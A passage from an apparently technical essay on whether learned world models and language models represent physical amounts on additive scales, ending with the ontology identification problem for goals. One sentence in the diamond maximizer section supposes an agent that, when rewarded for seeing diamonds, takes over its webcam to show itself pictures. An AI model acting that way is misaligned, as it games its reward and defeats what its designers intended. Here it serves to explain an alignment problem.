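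In one of the experiments, 31 people valued two gambles that each offered a 95 percent chance of $96. The first paid $24 otherwise and the second paid nothing, yet only 19 people valued the first more highly. These data rule out that 75 percent or more of people would do so, but not that 50 percent or more would. Karabatsos counts this as weak support for the axiom that better prizes make better gambles.

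That is very weak support, since people tossing a coin would also get it right half the time. Random responses satisfy transitivity 75 percent of the time, because three strict comparisons among three objects have eight possible patterns and only two of them form a cycle. The investigator therefore has to set the required share well above the chance rate. The result can also depend on the prior. Three of 15 pairs of gambles failed even the 50 percent test under a prior that strongly favoured the axiom, but passed under a neutral one.

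Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, describe two ways inconsistent results can arise. In the first, a person has a fixed ranking but makes occasional errors, with a limit such as 20 percent on the error rate. In the second, the person makes no errors, but the ranking changes from trial to trial. A world model that samples its latent state at random might behave in the second way, with a different but internally consistent set of masses in each sample.

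Even if the ranking changes from sample to sample, only some results are possible. Suppose x outweighs y in 80 percent of samples and y outweighs z in 80 percent. Each result fails in 20 percent of samples, so both hold in at least 60 percent, and x must outweigh z in all of those. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used this kind of limit to show that people whose choices vary a lot can still be transitive. For up to five options, choices that respect all such limits are always consistent with a mixture of rankings.

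A network that doesn't sample gives the same prediction for the same frames, so repeating a comparison adds no information. Instead, the investigator has to vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting or the position of the blocks. The failure rate then applies only to scenes like those tested.

Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, describe a way to set the tolerance for violations of an axiom separately for each person. The axiom they tested is a condition for an interval scale. People compared the intensity of feelings, and the researchers fitted a scale and an error level to each person's comparisons. They then simulated 10,000 sets of responses from an ideal observer with the same scale and error level. A person failed only if the ideal observer had less than a 5 percent chance of following the axiom as rarely as that person did. Between 71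 percent (for amusement) and 97 percent (for pleasantness and disappointment) of people passed.

The same test would work for a model's predicted comparisons, but a pass means less if the comparisons are very noisy, because the ideal observer then also violates the axiom often. Reisenzein and Junge found that, among people who had passed, only 44 percent for pleasure and 23 percent for disgust gave direct numerical ratings that matched their own scale as closely as rating error allowed. This is a reason to rely on a model's predicted comparisons even if the model can also state a mass in kilograms.

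Axiom tests and goodness of fit can also support different rules. *Conjoint Analysis* used both to decide whether preferences combined three factors as x + y + z or as x(y + z), and reports several cases in which they disagreed. If they disagree about a model, the investigator can generate new piles for which the two rules predict different results.

### How much error to allow in a sum

Computer scientists have studied how to test whether an unknown function is additive by checking it at random points. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) checks, for example, whether f(x − y) equals f(x) − f(y). The number of checks depends on ε, the share of inputs on which the function may differ from the closest additive function. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) proves that a number proportional to 1/ε is enough, so halving ε only doubles the checks required.

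Those tests require exact equality, but *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that allows for error by using two tolerances. The test should accept a function that is always within α of an additive one, and reject one that every additive function misses by more than β on more than a share ε of inputs. For blocks, α might be 0.05 kilograms, β 0.5 kilograms and ε 1 percent. A model between these limits could pass or fail. The proofs assume that we can evaluate the function at any point, including negative amounts, so their guarantees don't directly apply to piles of blocks. But an investigator can still choose piles at random and state the tolerances in advance.

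If the error in every sum is small, an exactly additive scale also lies close to the model's rescaled readings. Suppose the rescaled reading f of a joined load always differs by at most 0.1 kilograms from the sum of its parts' readings. Then for two joined copies of a load x, the reading per copy, f(2x)/2, is within 0.05 kilograms of f(x). Doubling the number of copies again changes the reading per copy by at most 0.025 kilograms, and each further doubling halves this bound. These changes total at most 0.1 kilograms, so the reading per copy approaches a limit within 0.1 kilograms of f(x). The limits for different loads add exactly, because dividing an error of at most 0.1 kilograms by an ever larger number of copies shrinks it to zero.

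This is a case of a theorem by Hyers. *Stability of homomorphisms and derivations in C∗-ternary algebras* (2008) gives Rassias's 1978 generalisation, which allows the error to grow with the amounts, but more slowly than in proportion to them. A tolerance of 1 percent per sum doesn't meet this condition. If each doubling of a pile makes the reading another 1 percent too high, the reading will be about 10 percent too high after ten doublings, when the pile is 1,024 times its original size. The investigator should therefore test large piles directly instead of relying on small percentage errors in small ones.

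### Agreement between retrained models

A model might pass all these tests while another model trained the same way gives the blocks different relative masses. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes judging a learned measuring function by its stability. If we retrain a model, or use it in a new setting that doesn't change the quantity, the measurements should agree up to the permissible transformations of the scale, so two models can agree even if they give masses in different units.

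Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors. On later data, the models were similar in prediction error, reliability of confidence ranges and sensitivity to added noise. But the difference between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature, by a few tenths of a degree. Žliobaitė concludes that the measurement is not well defined, and that the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. That conclusion seems strong for such a small difference, since a user who needs temperatures only to the nearest degree could treat the models as equivalent. Žliobaitė gives no numerical threshold and leaves statistical guarantees as an open problem.

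For the blocks, the investigator could train several models from different random initial parameters, fit a rescaling to each from its own joined readings, and compare ratios. If b is twice as heavy as a in one model and 1.7 times as heavy in another, the models differ by more than the choice of unit. This comparison doesn't require the true masses. But matching ratios alone aren't evidence of addition, because every model could have the same logarithmic readings or share the same error.

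## What has been found inside trained world models

Bao searched for a representation of energy inside a world model, using the damped pendulum and untrained networks described earlier as controls. The model, a 13.5-million-parameter version of DreamerV3, updates its internal state with every frame. Bao trained it only on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, without labels for angle, speed or energy. A single frame doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving, so the model had to infer speed from the sequence.

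### An energy-like quantity in a pendulum model

After training, Bao froze the network and kept the 12 directions along which its internal state varied most. The candidates for a conserved quantity were polynomials of degree up to 4 in those 12 coordinates, which have 1,819 adjustable coefficients. A conserved quantity should stay the same within one video and differ between videos, so Bao scored each candidate by

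(average variance within a video) / (total variance).

The score is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity and close to 1 for one that varies as much within a video as across the whole dataset. A standard eigenvalue calculation finds the polynomials with the lowest scores.

In three separately trained models, the quantity that Bao's search selected correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975, compared with 0.17 to 0.91 for the untrained networks. In models of the damped pendulum, the correlation was at most 0.09, and even the best candidate scored at least 0.98. This is the correct result, because every damped swing ends at rest in the same position, so a continuous function that stayed constant during every swing would have the same value everywhere.

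The score can't distinguish the energy E from E², because every function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. Bao therefore added a criterion from Hamiltonian mechanics, in which the gradient of the energy determines how the state moves. If F is the model's one-step change in its latent state, the search looks for a quantity C and a fixed matrix B such that

F ≈ B∇C.

B must be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. This makes B∇C perpendicular to ∇C, so C doesn't change as the state moves.

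Suppose the equation holds for E with some matrix B. The gradient of E² is 2E∇E, so E² would need the matrix B/(2E). That matrix varies with E, so no fixed matrix works for E². Replacing E with aE + b only requires dividing B by the constant a, so the criterion leaves the choice of unit and zero open, as on an interval scale.

This argument requires B to be the same everywhere in the latent space, but B generally varies with the state when the coordinates are curved. The equation also fitted poorly. Its residual was 0.83 to 0.87 for the frictionless pendulum, not far below the 0.93 to 0.96 for the damped one. Dropping the criterion lowered the correlation with energy only from 0.973 to 0.950. Even a correlation of 0.973 is weak evidence about scale, because E² has a correlation of about 0.95 with E for the starting angles and speeds that Bao used.

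Bao also tested whether the quantity matters to the model's predictions. When the model predicts many frames without seeing new ones, C drifts away from its starting value C₀. At each step, Bao moved the latent state z part of the way back:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C / |∇C|².

With α at its highest setting, the error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three models. Using random polynomials instead of C usually increased the error, with a median increase of 54 percent. But in one model, 3 of the 20 random polynomials reduced the error more than C did, the best by 22 percent. The benefit was therefore specific to C in only the other two models.

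This is better evidence that the model's predictions depend on something like energy than a correlation would be, but it provides no information about scale. For small drifts, replacing C with an increasing function g(C) multiplies both C − C₀ and the gradient by the slope of g, and multiplies the denominator by the slope squared. The slopes cancel, so correcting the logarithm of energy would improve the predictions about as much as correcting the energy.

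A single pendulum can't show whether the quantity adds across objects, because there is no second energy to add. The polynomial Bao found takes the latent state of one pendulum as its input and is not defined for a pair.

### When a model conserves the wrong quantity

A model can also keep a learned energy-like number nearly constant while the true energy of the motion it predicts drifts. In *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, Wang (2026) gives the example of a planet orbiting a star. The model was designed to conserve such a number, which changed by only 0.034 per step, but the number didn't match the planet's true energy and angular momentum. Wang explains that this kind of design restricts the general form of the motion but not which quantity stays constant.

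Wang converts the latent state into a position and a momentum, then calculates the energy from those with the textbook formula. Wang also trains a separate small network, without energy labels, to compute a number C from the latent state that stays constant along each trajectory and differs between trajectories. Wang then fits an increasing function g that converts C to energy.

Suppose g(C) is always within η of the energy, the slope of g is never more than L, and C drifts by at most δ per step. After n steps, the energy has changed by at most

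2η + Lnδ.

The first term covers the conversion error at the start and end, and the second covers the drift in between. For a pendulum, Wang used a smooth curve whose slope stayed between 0.242 and 0.606. It explained 98.4 percent of the variance in energy at levels between those used to fit it, and 98.8 percent at levels outside their range. A straight line explained 95.0 and 96.7 percent, so C was nearly, but not exactly, linear in energy.

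When Wang allowed any increasing function, the fitted curve had slopes of around 100. If C drifts by 0.01 per step, the smooth curve limits the change in energy over ten steps to about 0.06 plus the conversion error, while the unrestricted curve limits it only to 10, which is too loose to be useful. Wang could guarantee about five steps within the chosen tolerance with the smooth curve, but none with the unrestricted one.

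The same problem affects any variable known only as a ranking, because a tiny drift in it could correspond to any change in the amount. Limiting how much the slope can vary restores some information about amounts. In Wang's case, the largest slope is about 2.5 times the smallest, so if one gap in C is more than 2.5 times as wide as another, it must also be the larger gap in energy. This comparison isn't possible with a ranking alone, and an interval scale would go further by giving exact ratios of gaps.

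Wang fitted g to energies calculated with the textbook formula, so the energy values still come from outside the model. Models trained on images instead of simpler measurements gave somewhat weaker results. In ten of them, the converted C explained 88 to 96 percent of the variance in energy, after Wang excluded the states (up to 2.3 percent of all states) where the conversion to position and momentum was unstable.

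### Which properties enter the latent state

A pendulum's energy can be calculated from its position and speed, which are both visible in a video. Mass is harder to learn because objects of different mass can look identical. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation called PokeWorld to study this. A robot finger pushes a single object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes while its appearance stays the same.

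The team trained models that differed in which sensor data they received and which they predicted. All predicted their own future latent states, and some also predicted touch or the finger's motion. The team then froze each model and fitted linear readouts. The table gives the share of variance these readouts explained on new episodes. A negative value means a readout did worse than always guessing the average.

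| Inputs | Additional prediction targets | Log mass | Drag | Log stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, finger motion and touch | Finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness could be read from the model only when the model had to predict touch. Receiving touch as an input made no difference. Tan and colleagues explain that when training penalises squared error, the best prediction is an average over the possible futures, so representing a property improves the prediction only if the property changes that average. A stiffer object produces a higher peak contact force but moves in almost the same way, so training a model to predict only future latent states does little to make it represent stiffness.

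How far ahead the model is trained to predict also affects how well velocity can be read from it. Speed barely changes the next frame but greatly changes the position 16 frames later. In one comparison, a linear readout explained 30 percent of the variance in velocity when the model predicted only the next step, and 64 percent when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

We can't tell from these scores whether the models hold mass or its logarithm. The team fitted the readouts to log mass, and the masses ranged only from 0.5 to 3. Over that range, a latent variable exactly proportional to mass would explain 95 percent of the variance in log mass, and no model in the table came close to that.

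The team's tests of the predictions are more informative about amounts. The team compared how much drag shortens an object's glide in the model's predictions and in the simulator. If the model had only ranked objects by drag, we could expect its predicted glides to shorten as drag increased, but not at any particular rate. In the model that received and predicted every kind of data, the predicted glides shortened at 1.04 times the simulator's rate, although they were too short overall.

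Accurate readouts didn't guarantee accurate predictions. The team trained another model with extra targets meant to make each property readable. A linear readout then recovered drag almost perfectly from glides, yet the model predicted longer glides as drag increased, reversing the true order. For mass, the extra targets raised the readout's score from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 23 percent as strongly as in the simulator. Even a model given the true mass reached 56 percent.

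Data from a real robot gave a similar result for force. In an untrained network that received force measurements, a linear readout explained 91 percent of the variance in the current force. It explained 88 percent after the network was trained to predict force along with the other data, but its score fell below zero when the network was trained only to predict future latent states. Training can therefore make a quantity impossible to recover with a linear readout, even when the model receives that quantity directly.

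A readout may also be poor because the data never revealed the property. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) studied a simulated soft object with three possible levels of stiffness. Readouts from the full images identified the correct level about 33 percent of the time, no better than chance. Readouts from the simulator's exact record of particle positions, velocities and deformations were correct only 28.5 to 39.5 percent of the time. When Subramanian supplied the material constants that define stiffness, a small network identified the level every time. The forces in these episodes were evidently too weak or too brief to reveal stiffness, so the world model failed to represent it because of the data rather than the training.

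The images also hid mass. The program that drew them divided the density in each frame by the highest density in that frame, so doubling every density left the picture unchanged. A model given only such pictures of density can't even rank two objects by mass when they appear in separate frames.

One solution is to add the physical quantities to the training targets. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained only to predict its future latent states with one also trained to reproduce a simulated robot's joint angles, position and orientation. The correlation between readouts of the gripper's orientation and the true values was at most 0.11 in the first model and up to 0.98 in the second. The correlation for a linear readout of the gripper's velocity, which was not a training target, rose from 0.44 to 0.69.

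The added targets already have a scale, because their labels give angles in fixed units. They also include changes in joint angle over one, two and three frames. The joining operation here would be performing one movement after another, and the changes add, so a turn of 5 degrees followed by one of 3 degrees is a turn of 8 degrees. But Yan and colleagues tested readouts of change only between neighbouring frames, so their tests can't show whether the model's readings for two short movements sum to its reading for the whole movement.

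### Energy as a sum over parts of a fluid

An amount can also be a total over the parts of one system. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, fitted readouts of total internal energy to frozen models of three simulated fluids: a turbulent gas layer, the outer layers of a red supergiant star and a supernova. Each readout applied a single linear function to the latent variables at every point of the fluid and summed the results.

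In tests on new conditions, such as unfamiliar cooling rates, the totals from the best models of the gas layer and the star had correlations of 0.83 and 0.91 with the true energy. The team then searched for a formula that reproduced the gas readout and found that the energy at each point was about 1.48 times the pressure, where the correct factor is 1.5.

This still does not show that the model adds energies, because the sum was built into the readout and the labels were true energies. The recovered formula is also less impressive because pressure was one of the model's inputs, and the current energy of the gas is 1.5 times the sum of the input pressures. A comparison using raw inputs gave a correlation of only 0.32, but it fitted an ordinary linear regression to all the input values instead of using the same local function and sum.

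The readings also have large errors in the amounts, which the correlations don't show. A correlation stays the same if we multiply all the readings by a positive constant or add a constant to them, so it doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point. The average percentage error, which depends on both, was 37 percent for the gas layer and 18 percent for the star.

The supernova results show why the team froze the models before fitting a readout. No model predicted the supernova well, and readouts from the frozen models had correlations of about 0.2 at most. When the team instead retrained a whole network on energy labels, the correlation rose to 0.71 and the average error fell from 140 to 18 percent, because the network had learned about energy from the labels.

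### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Retraining is also central to a dispute about whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance. The team then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the predicted forces.

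The formula differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and none of the five was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. This expression rises and falls repeatedly as the mass increases, so the model's forces didn't even rank planets by mass. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

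The training data may explain part of this failure. As with the bodies that Lemos and colleagues studied, a planet's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. This simulation left out the forces between planets, so the only evidence of a planet's mass was the star's small movement in response to it. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, while the model's position grid had steps of about 0.014 times that distance. In most of the simulated systems, the orbits therefore probably revealed very little about planets' masses. But they showed distances clearly, and the formulas got the dependence on distance wrong too.

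Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a frozen transformer and a linear readout of the force. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. After the team retrained the whole network to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. The retraining data contained only one value for the star's mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance.

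These results are compatible, because a readout tests whether the network contains information about force, while Vafa and colleagues examined whether the network relies on Newtonian quantities when it learns a new task. The readout also doesn't show how mass enters the law. The formula that Internò and colleagues derived from it contains 1/r², where r is the distance to the star, plus a leftover term that depends on both distance and the star's mass.

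Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the original failure and found that the network's input format had broken up the scale of position. The format divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector, which started with random values. The network therefore had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies between bins 2,999 and 3,001. After the network had trained on 20 billion of these bin labels, the vectors followed the broad order of the bins but not their finer order, and the best linear readout still explained only 86 percent of the variance in position.

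Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear readouts explained about 99.8 percent of the variance in the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, but only about 90 percent of the variance in the force. With two positions, the readouts explained 99.9 percent of the variance in the force and about 90 percent for the ellipse. The network with the longer history predicted distant future positions more accurately, even though its readouts explained less of the variance in the force.

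The output format probably explains why force appears on a linear scale in the network with two positions. For a short time step Δ, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration.

The network must output a position, so any effect of gravity it computes has to enter the output as an acceleration multiplied by a constant. It could store the logarithm of the acceleration in an early layer, but it would have to convert it back before the output. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass and included no forces between planets, so their result doesn't show how a network represents mass.

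### How language models represent the size of numbers

Language models learn about amounts mostly from text, and researchers have disagreed about the scale they use for numbers. Some studies found a linear code, some a logarithmic code, and others a periodic code that repeats every ten numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the linear and logarithmic codes by measuring distances between a model's internal vectors for different numbers. The gap between 100 and 200 is ten times the gap between 10 and 20 in a linear code, while the two gaps are equal in a logarithmic code.

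Cacioli tested 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama and Mistral. In Llama's best layers, differences in the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 percent of the variance in the distances between their internal representations, while ordinary differences explained 14 to 32 percent. The logarithm also fitted better for durations and lengths, in both models and in all the later layers tested. Because this test compares the sizes of gaps, it gives more information about scale than a test of order.

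The studies that found a linear code relied on linear readouts, but Cacioli points out that these can also succeed on a logarithmic code. Linear readouts are even less informative when the test includes few numbers. Llama's internal vectors have 4,096 components, so a linear readout could fit almost any values assigned to 26 numbers, including random values. Cacioli's own readouts of log magnitude fitted perfectly in every layer, so the study didn't use quality of fit to choose a layer.

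*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also used linear readouts to recover the logarithms of numbers from Mistral. The readouts explained more than 99.8 percent of the variance on a dataset that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, but only 51 percent in another test, so the result depends on the text in which the numbers appear.

A logarithmic code could reflect how often numbers occur. In Cacioli's sample of web text, the frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. A system with limited precision makes fewer errors overall if it separates common small numbers more widely than rare large ones. As with the simulated robot arm, the scale would then depend on the training data rather than on how the amounts combine.

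The logarithmic pattern also poorly predicted what the models could do. Both models compared durations and lengths no better than chance, although their vectors for these quantities followed the logarithm. Cacioli also changed the vectors along the direction that best predicted log magnitude. In early layers, this affected comparisons of numbers 4.1 times as much as changes in random directions did. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

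The periodic code can add numbers without ranking them. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. The angles sum to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the correct last digit of 15. But the code violates positivity, one of the axioms for a balance, because adding 8 to 7 gives a smaller reading than 7. To get the whole answer, the model also needs a rough estimate of the total. If a logarithmic code places the total between 11 and 19, a last digit of 5 identifies it as 15.

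*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model examined. The same patterns appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, since some last digits are more common than others. Their presence therefore doesn't show that a model can use them for arithmetic.

To test this, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text and fitted linear readouts to predict each number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. A transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older design, scored at chance even though its pattern with period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the ten groups overlapped.

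The team also trained networks from scratch on addition problems. When the answers spanned several tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), the networks developed circular codes. Each token held three digits, so the network had to compute a sum that returns to zero at 1,000. When the whole answer fitted into one token, the code depended on the training algorithm. Training on sums can therefore favour a code that adds, but these networks were adding written numbers, not physical quantities.

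### Whether these studies joined objects

None of the studies in this section combined two physical objects and compared a model's reading for the pair with the sum of its readings for the separate objects. Fu and colleagues trained on sums of written numbers, not physical quantities. Internò and colleagues added energies over the parts of a fluid, but their readout did the addition.

PokeWorld could be extended to include such a test. Suppose the finger gives the same brief push to objects with masses of 1 and 2, and then to the two glued together. If the first object gains 1 metre per second, the second should gain 0.5 and the pair 0.33. The reciprocals of these gains are 1, 2 and 3, which add as the masses do. If a model trained only on single objects predicted 0.33 for the pair, that would be evidence that it adds masses. A prediction of 0.45 would instead fit the right-angle rule, which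 gives the pair a mass of √5.

Bao's search could also be repeated with the earlier example of two pendulums joined by a weak spring. If the sum of their C values stayed nearly constant as they exchanged energy, C would have to be nearly linear in energy. This would settle the choice of scale, which data from a single pendulum cannot determine.

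## Finding the same quantity after a model's basic concepts change

Suppose a model has a latent variable for mass that passes every test of addition, and someone writes a goal in terms of that variable. Later the model learns from new data, or engineers replace it, and the new version divides the world into different things. The variable in the goal may then no longer exist. AI researchers call the basic things and properties in a model its ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of a model's representation of the world correspond to the things a goal refers to.

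### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the problem with an imaginary machine that makes as much diamond as it can. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the technical explainer website Arbital, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. The goal adds up this number over time, so a thousand such atoms that last ten seconds count as much as ten thousand that last one second. The problem is still unsolved, even though diamond seems much easier to define than human welfare and the thought experiment gives the machine unlimited computing power.

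A count has a natural unit. Once we have decided which things to count, the numbers are fixed, whereas converting kilograms to grams multiplies every mass by 1,000. We need to choose a unit only if we multiply the count by time, which we could measure in seconds or years.

To find diamonds in a model, we need to know its format. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could predict its sensory inputs. We know what such a program's outputs mean because they predict those inputs, such as the signal from a webcam. But there is no general rule for finding carbon atoms inside an arbitrary program. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds would not help, since it could take control of the webcam and show them to itself.

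Arbital then removes this difficulty by allowing only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, as in physics before the discovery of the nucleus. Each atom is represented as an entry with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. A short program can then count the carbon atoms whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms.

This works until the agent gets data from nuclear physics experiments. No allowed hypothesis contains nuclei, so the simplest one that fits the data describes a universe where an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in that outer universe. It would behave exactly like an agent that placed no value on diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

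Human chemists handled the same discovery easily. They concluded that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and went on talking about carbon. Arbital calls the corresponding step for a machine "utility rebinding", in which the goal comes to refer to the matching things in the new model. The article says there is no known candidate formula for doing this, even with unlimited computing power. It also says the problem would probably arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

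### Deciding what counts as carbon

A carbon-14 atom has six protons, like ordinary carbon-12, but two more neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds, though it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. Before anyone knew about neutrons, nobody had decided whether "carbon" should include carbon-14. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but a goal written before their discovery would not have mentioned neutrons.

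Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon also affects whether neighbouring atoms count as diamond. Suppose 10 carbon-14 atoms lie far apart inside a large diamond. If they don't count as carbon, the amount of diamond falls by 50 atoms, because it loses those 10 and their 40 neighbours, each of which is bound to only three atoms that count as carbon.

The axioms for addition can't settle the question. If we put two diamonds in a box without letting them bond, their counts add under either definition.

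### What addition preserves

Addition does help to convert an amount once we know which things in the two models correspond. Suppose we can match each load a in an old model with a load t(a) in a new one. The matching has to preserve the order of the loads, and it has to preserve joining, so that t(a ∘ b) is equivalent to t(a) ∘ t(b). Let m be the old model's additive reading and n the new model's. Then

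n(t(a ∘ b)) = n(t(a)) + n(t(b)).

This makes n(t(a)) another additive, order-preserving assignment of numbers to the old loads. The uniqueness theorem then implies that n(t(a)) = αm(a) for some positive number α.

One known object is enough to find α. If a brick measures 5 in the old model and 2 in the new one, α is 0.4, so a goal of gathering 300 old units becomes 120 new ones. A second object can test the match. If it measures 10 in the old model, it should measure 4 in the new one. A measurement of 6 would show that the objects or the joining operations don't correspond.

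If the two models shared only an ordering, 10 could become 6 just as well as 4, because some increasing function turns 5 into 2 and 10 into 6. The goal of 300 units could then become almost any number above 6. Comparing more objects would narrow the range, but we could convert the goal exactly only if a known load measured 300.

The joining operation may also be easier to match between the old and new models than the objects it joins. A robot that puts two lumps of coal in one pan makes the same movements whether its model represents the coal as atoms, as nuclei and electrons, or as something else. An investigator can therefore look for the variable in the new model whose values add when the robot combines the lumps.

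### Why known objects are still necessary

We can't tell which quantity a variable represents just from the fact that it adds. Mass, volume and length can each take any positive value, and each has an order and a form of addition. Their mathematical structure is the same. When someone pours liquids into a tank, the masses add and so do the volumes (if we ignore small changes from mixing). A model of the tank could contain both variables, and we couldn't work out from the axioms alone which one is mass.

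We can tell mass and volume apart with objects whose masses we already know. A kilogram of iron and a kilogram of wood should have the same reading for mass but very different readings for volume.

An investigator can also use known objects to undo a linear mixture of additive quantities, such as the earlier mixture of energy and momentum. Suppose a new model has two additive variables, u and v. Unknown to the investigator, u is mass in kilograms plus volume in litres, and v is mass minus volume. The investigator looks for numbers p and q that make pu + qv equal to the mass.

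A kilogram of water has a volume of one litre, so u is 2 and v is 0, and p must be 1/2. More water doesn't help determine q, because v is 0 for any amount of water. A litre of iron has a mass of about 7.9 kilograms, so u is 8.9 and v is 6.9. Then 4.45 + 6.9q = 7.9, so q is also 1/2. Separating two quantities therefore takes at least two reference objects with different ratios of one quantity to the other.

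### When mass stops adding

Sometimes a discovery shows that the old quantity never added exactly. An object's rest mass is its mass when it isn't moving as a whole. In atomic mass units, a free proton has a rest mass of 1.007276 and a free neutron 1.008665, for a total of 2.015941. When they bind, they form a deuteron with a rest mass of only 2.013553.

The difference of 0.002388 units, or about 0.12 percent, corresponds to the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the two particles apart. When the particles bind, this energy leaves as a gamma ray of about 2.2 million electronvolts. Total energy is conserved if we include the gamma ray.

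As with the energy of the magnets described earlier, no rescaling can make rest mass add here, because the same two particles have one total when they are far apart and another when they are bound. So a goal written in terms of an additive mass needs a successor, and there are several candidates:

| Possible successor to mass | Proton and neutron apart | After they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Rest masses of the separate objects, added up | 2.015941 | 2.013553 |
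| Rest masses the particles would have if free, added up | 2.015941 | 2.015941 |
| Number of protons and neutrons | 2 | 2 |
| Total energy, including the gamma ray, in units of mass | 2.015941 | 2.015941 |

For ordinary objects, these quantities are proportional to within about 1 percent, so an old model trained on piles of bricks would not have needed to distinguish them. But preserving one can require different actions from preserving another. Fusing 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen into helium leaves about 993 kilograms. If a machine's goal is to keep as much rest mass as possible, it should avoid fusion. If its goal is to keep as many protons and neutrons in total as possible, fusion makes no difference. If its goal is to keep as much total energy as possible on the site, fusion is acceptable only if the released energy stays there.

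The best successor to mass depends on what someone used mass for. A shipowner who needs ballast should choose what a balance measures, which is close to rest mass. A builder probably cares about the number of atoms of each kind, and someone storing fuel cares about energy. Physically, total energy is the strongest candidate because it is conserved, and it is additive if we count interaction energies as parts. But it also includes heat and light, so equal amounts of total energy may not be equally useful to a builder.

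We can use the axioms to test which of these quantities add under a given joining operation. The axioms rule out rest mass as an additive quantity when nuclei fuse, but they allow the other three. They also allow rest mass when objects merely share a box. Choosing among the allowed quantities requires knowing what the goal is for.

### De Blanc's map between states

One way to translate a goal automatically is to match the states of the two models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers models with a finite number of hidden states, where probabilities govern how each action changes the state and which sensor readings each state produces. The method gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

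To choose the distributions, a program also builds a map from old states to new ones. It translates a new state into old states, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back. It tries to make the outcome as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The program does the same starting from an old state, and it also compares the sensor readings.

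De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The old model has four locations in a row, and the goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, but its sensors distinguish only the left end, the right end and the middle. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped the new ends to the old ends, the new second location to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new central location about equally to the old second and third. The right end still has a value of 1 and every other location has a value of 0, as most people would expect.

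The same mathematics describes a tank of grain if moving right means adding a scoop and moving left means removing one. Suppose the old goal valued the four levels at 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Blanc's map gives the five new levels values of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The first and last scoops each add 1 and the middle two each add 0.5, even though all the scoops are equal. The map preserves the highest and lowest values but not the additive structure.

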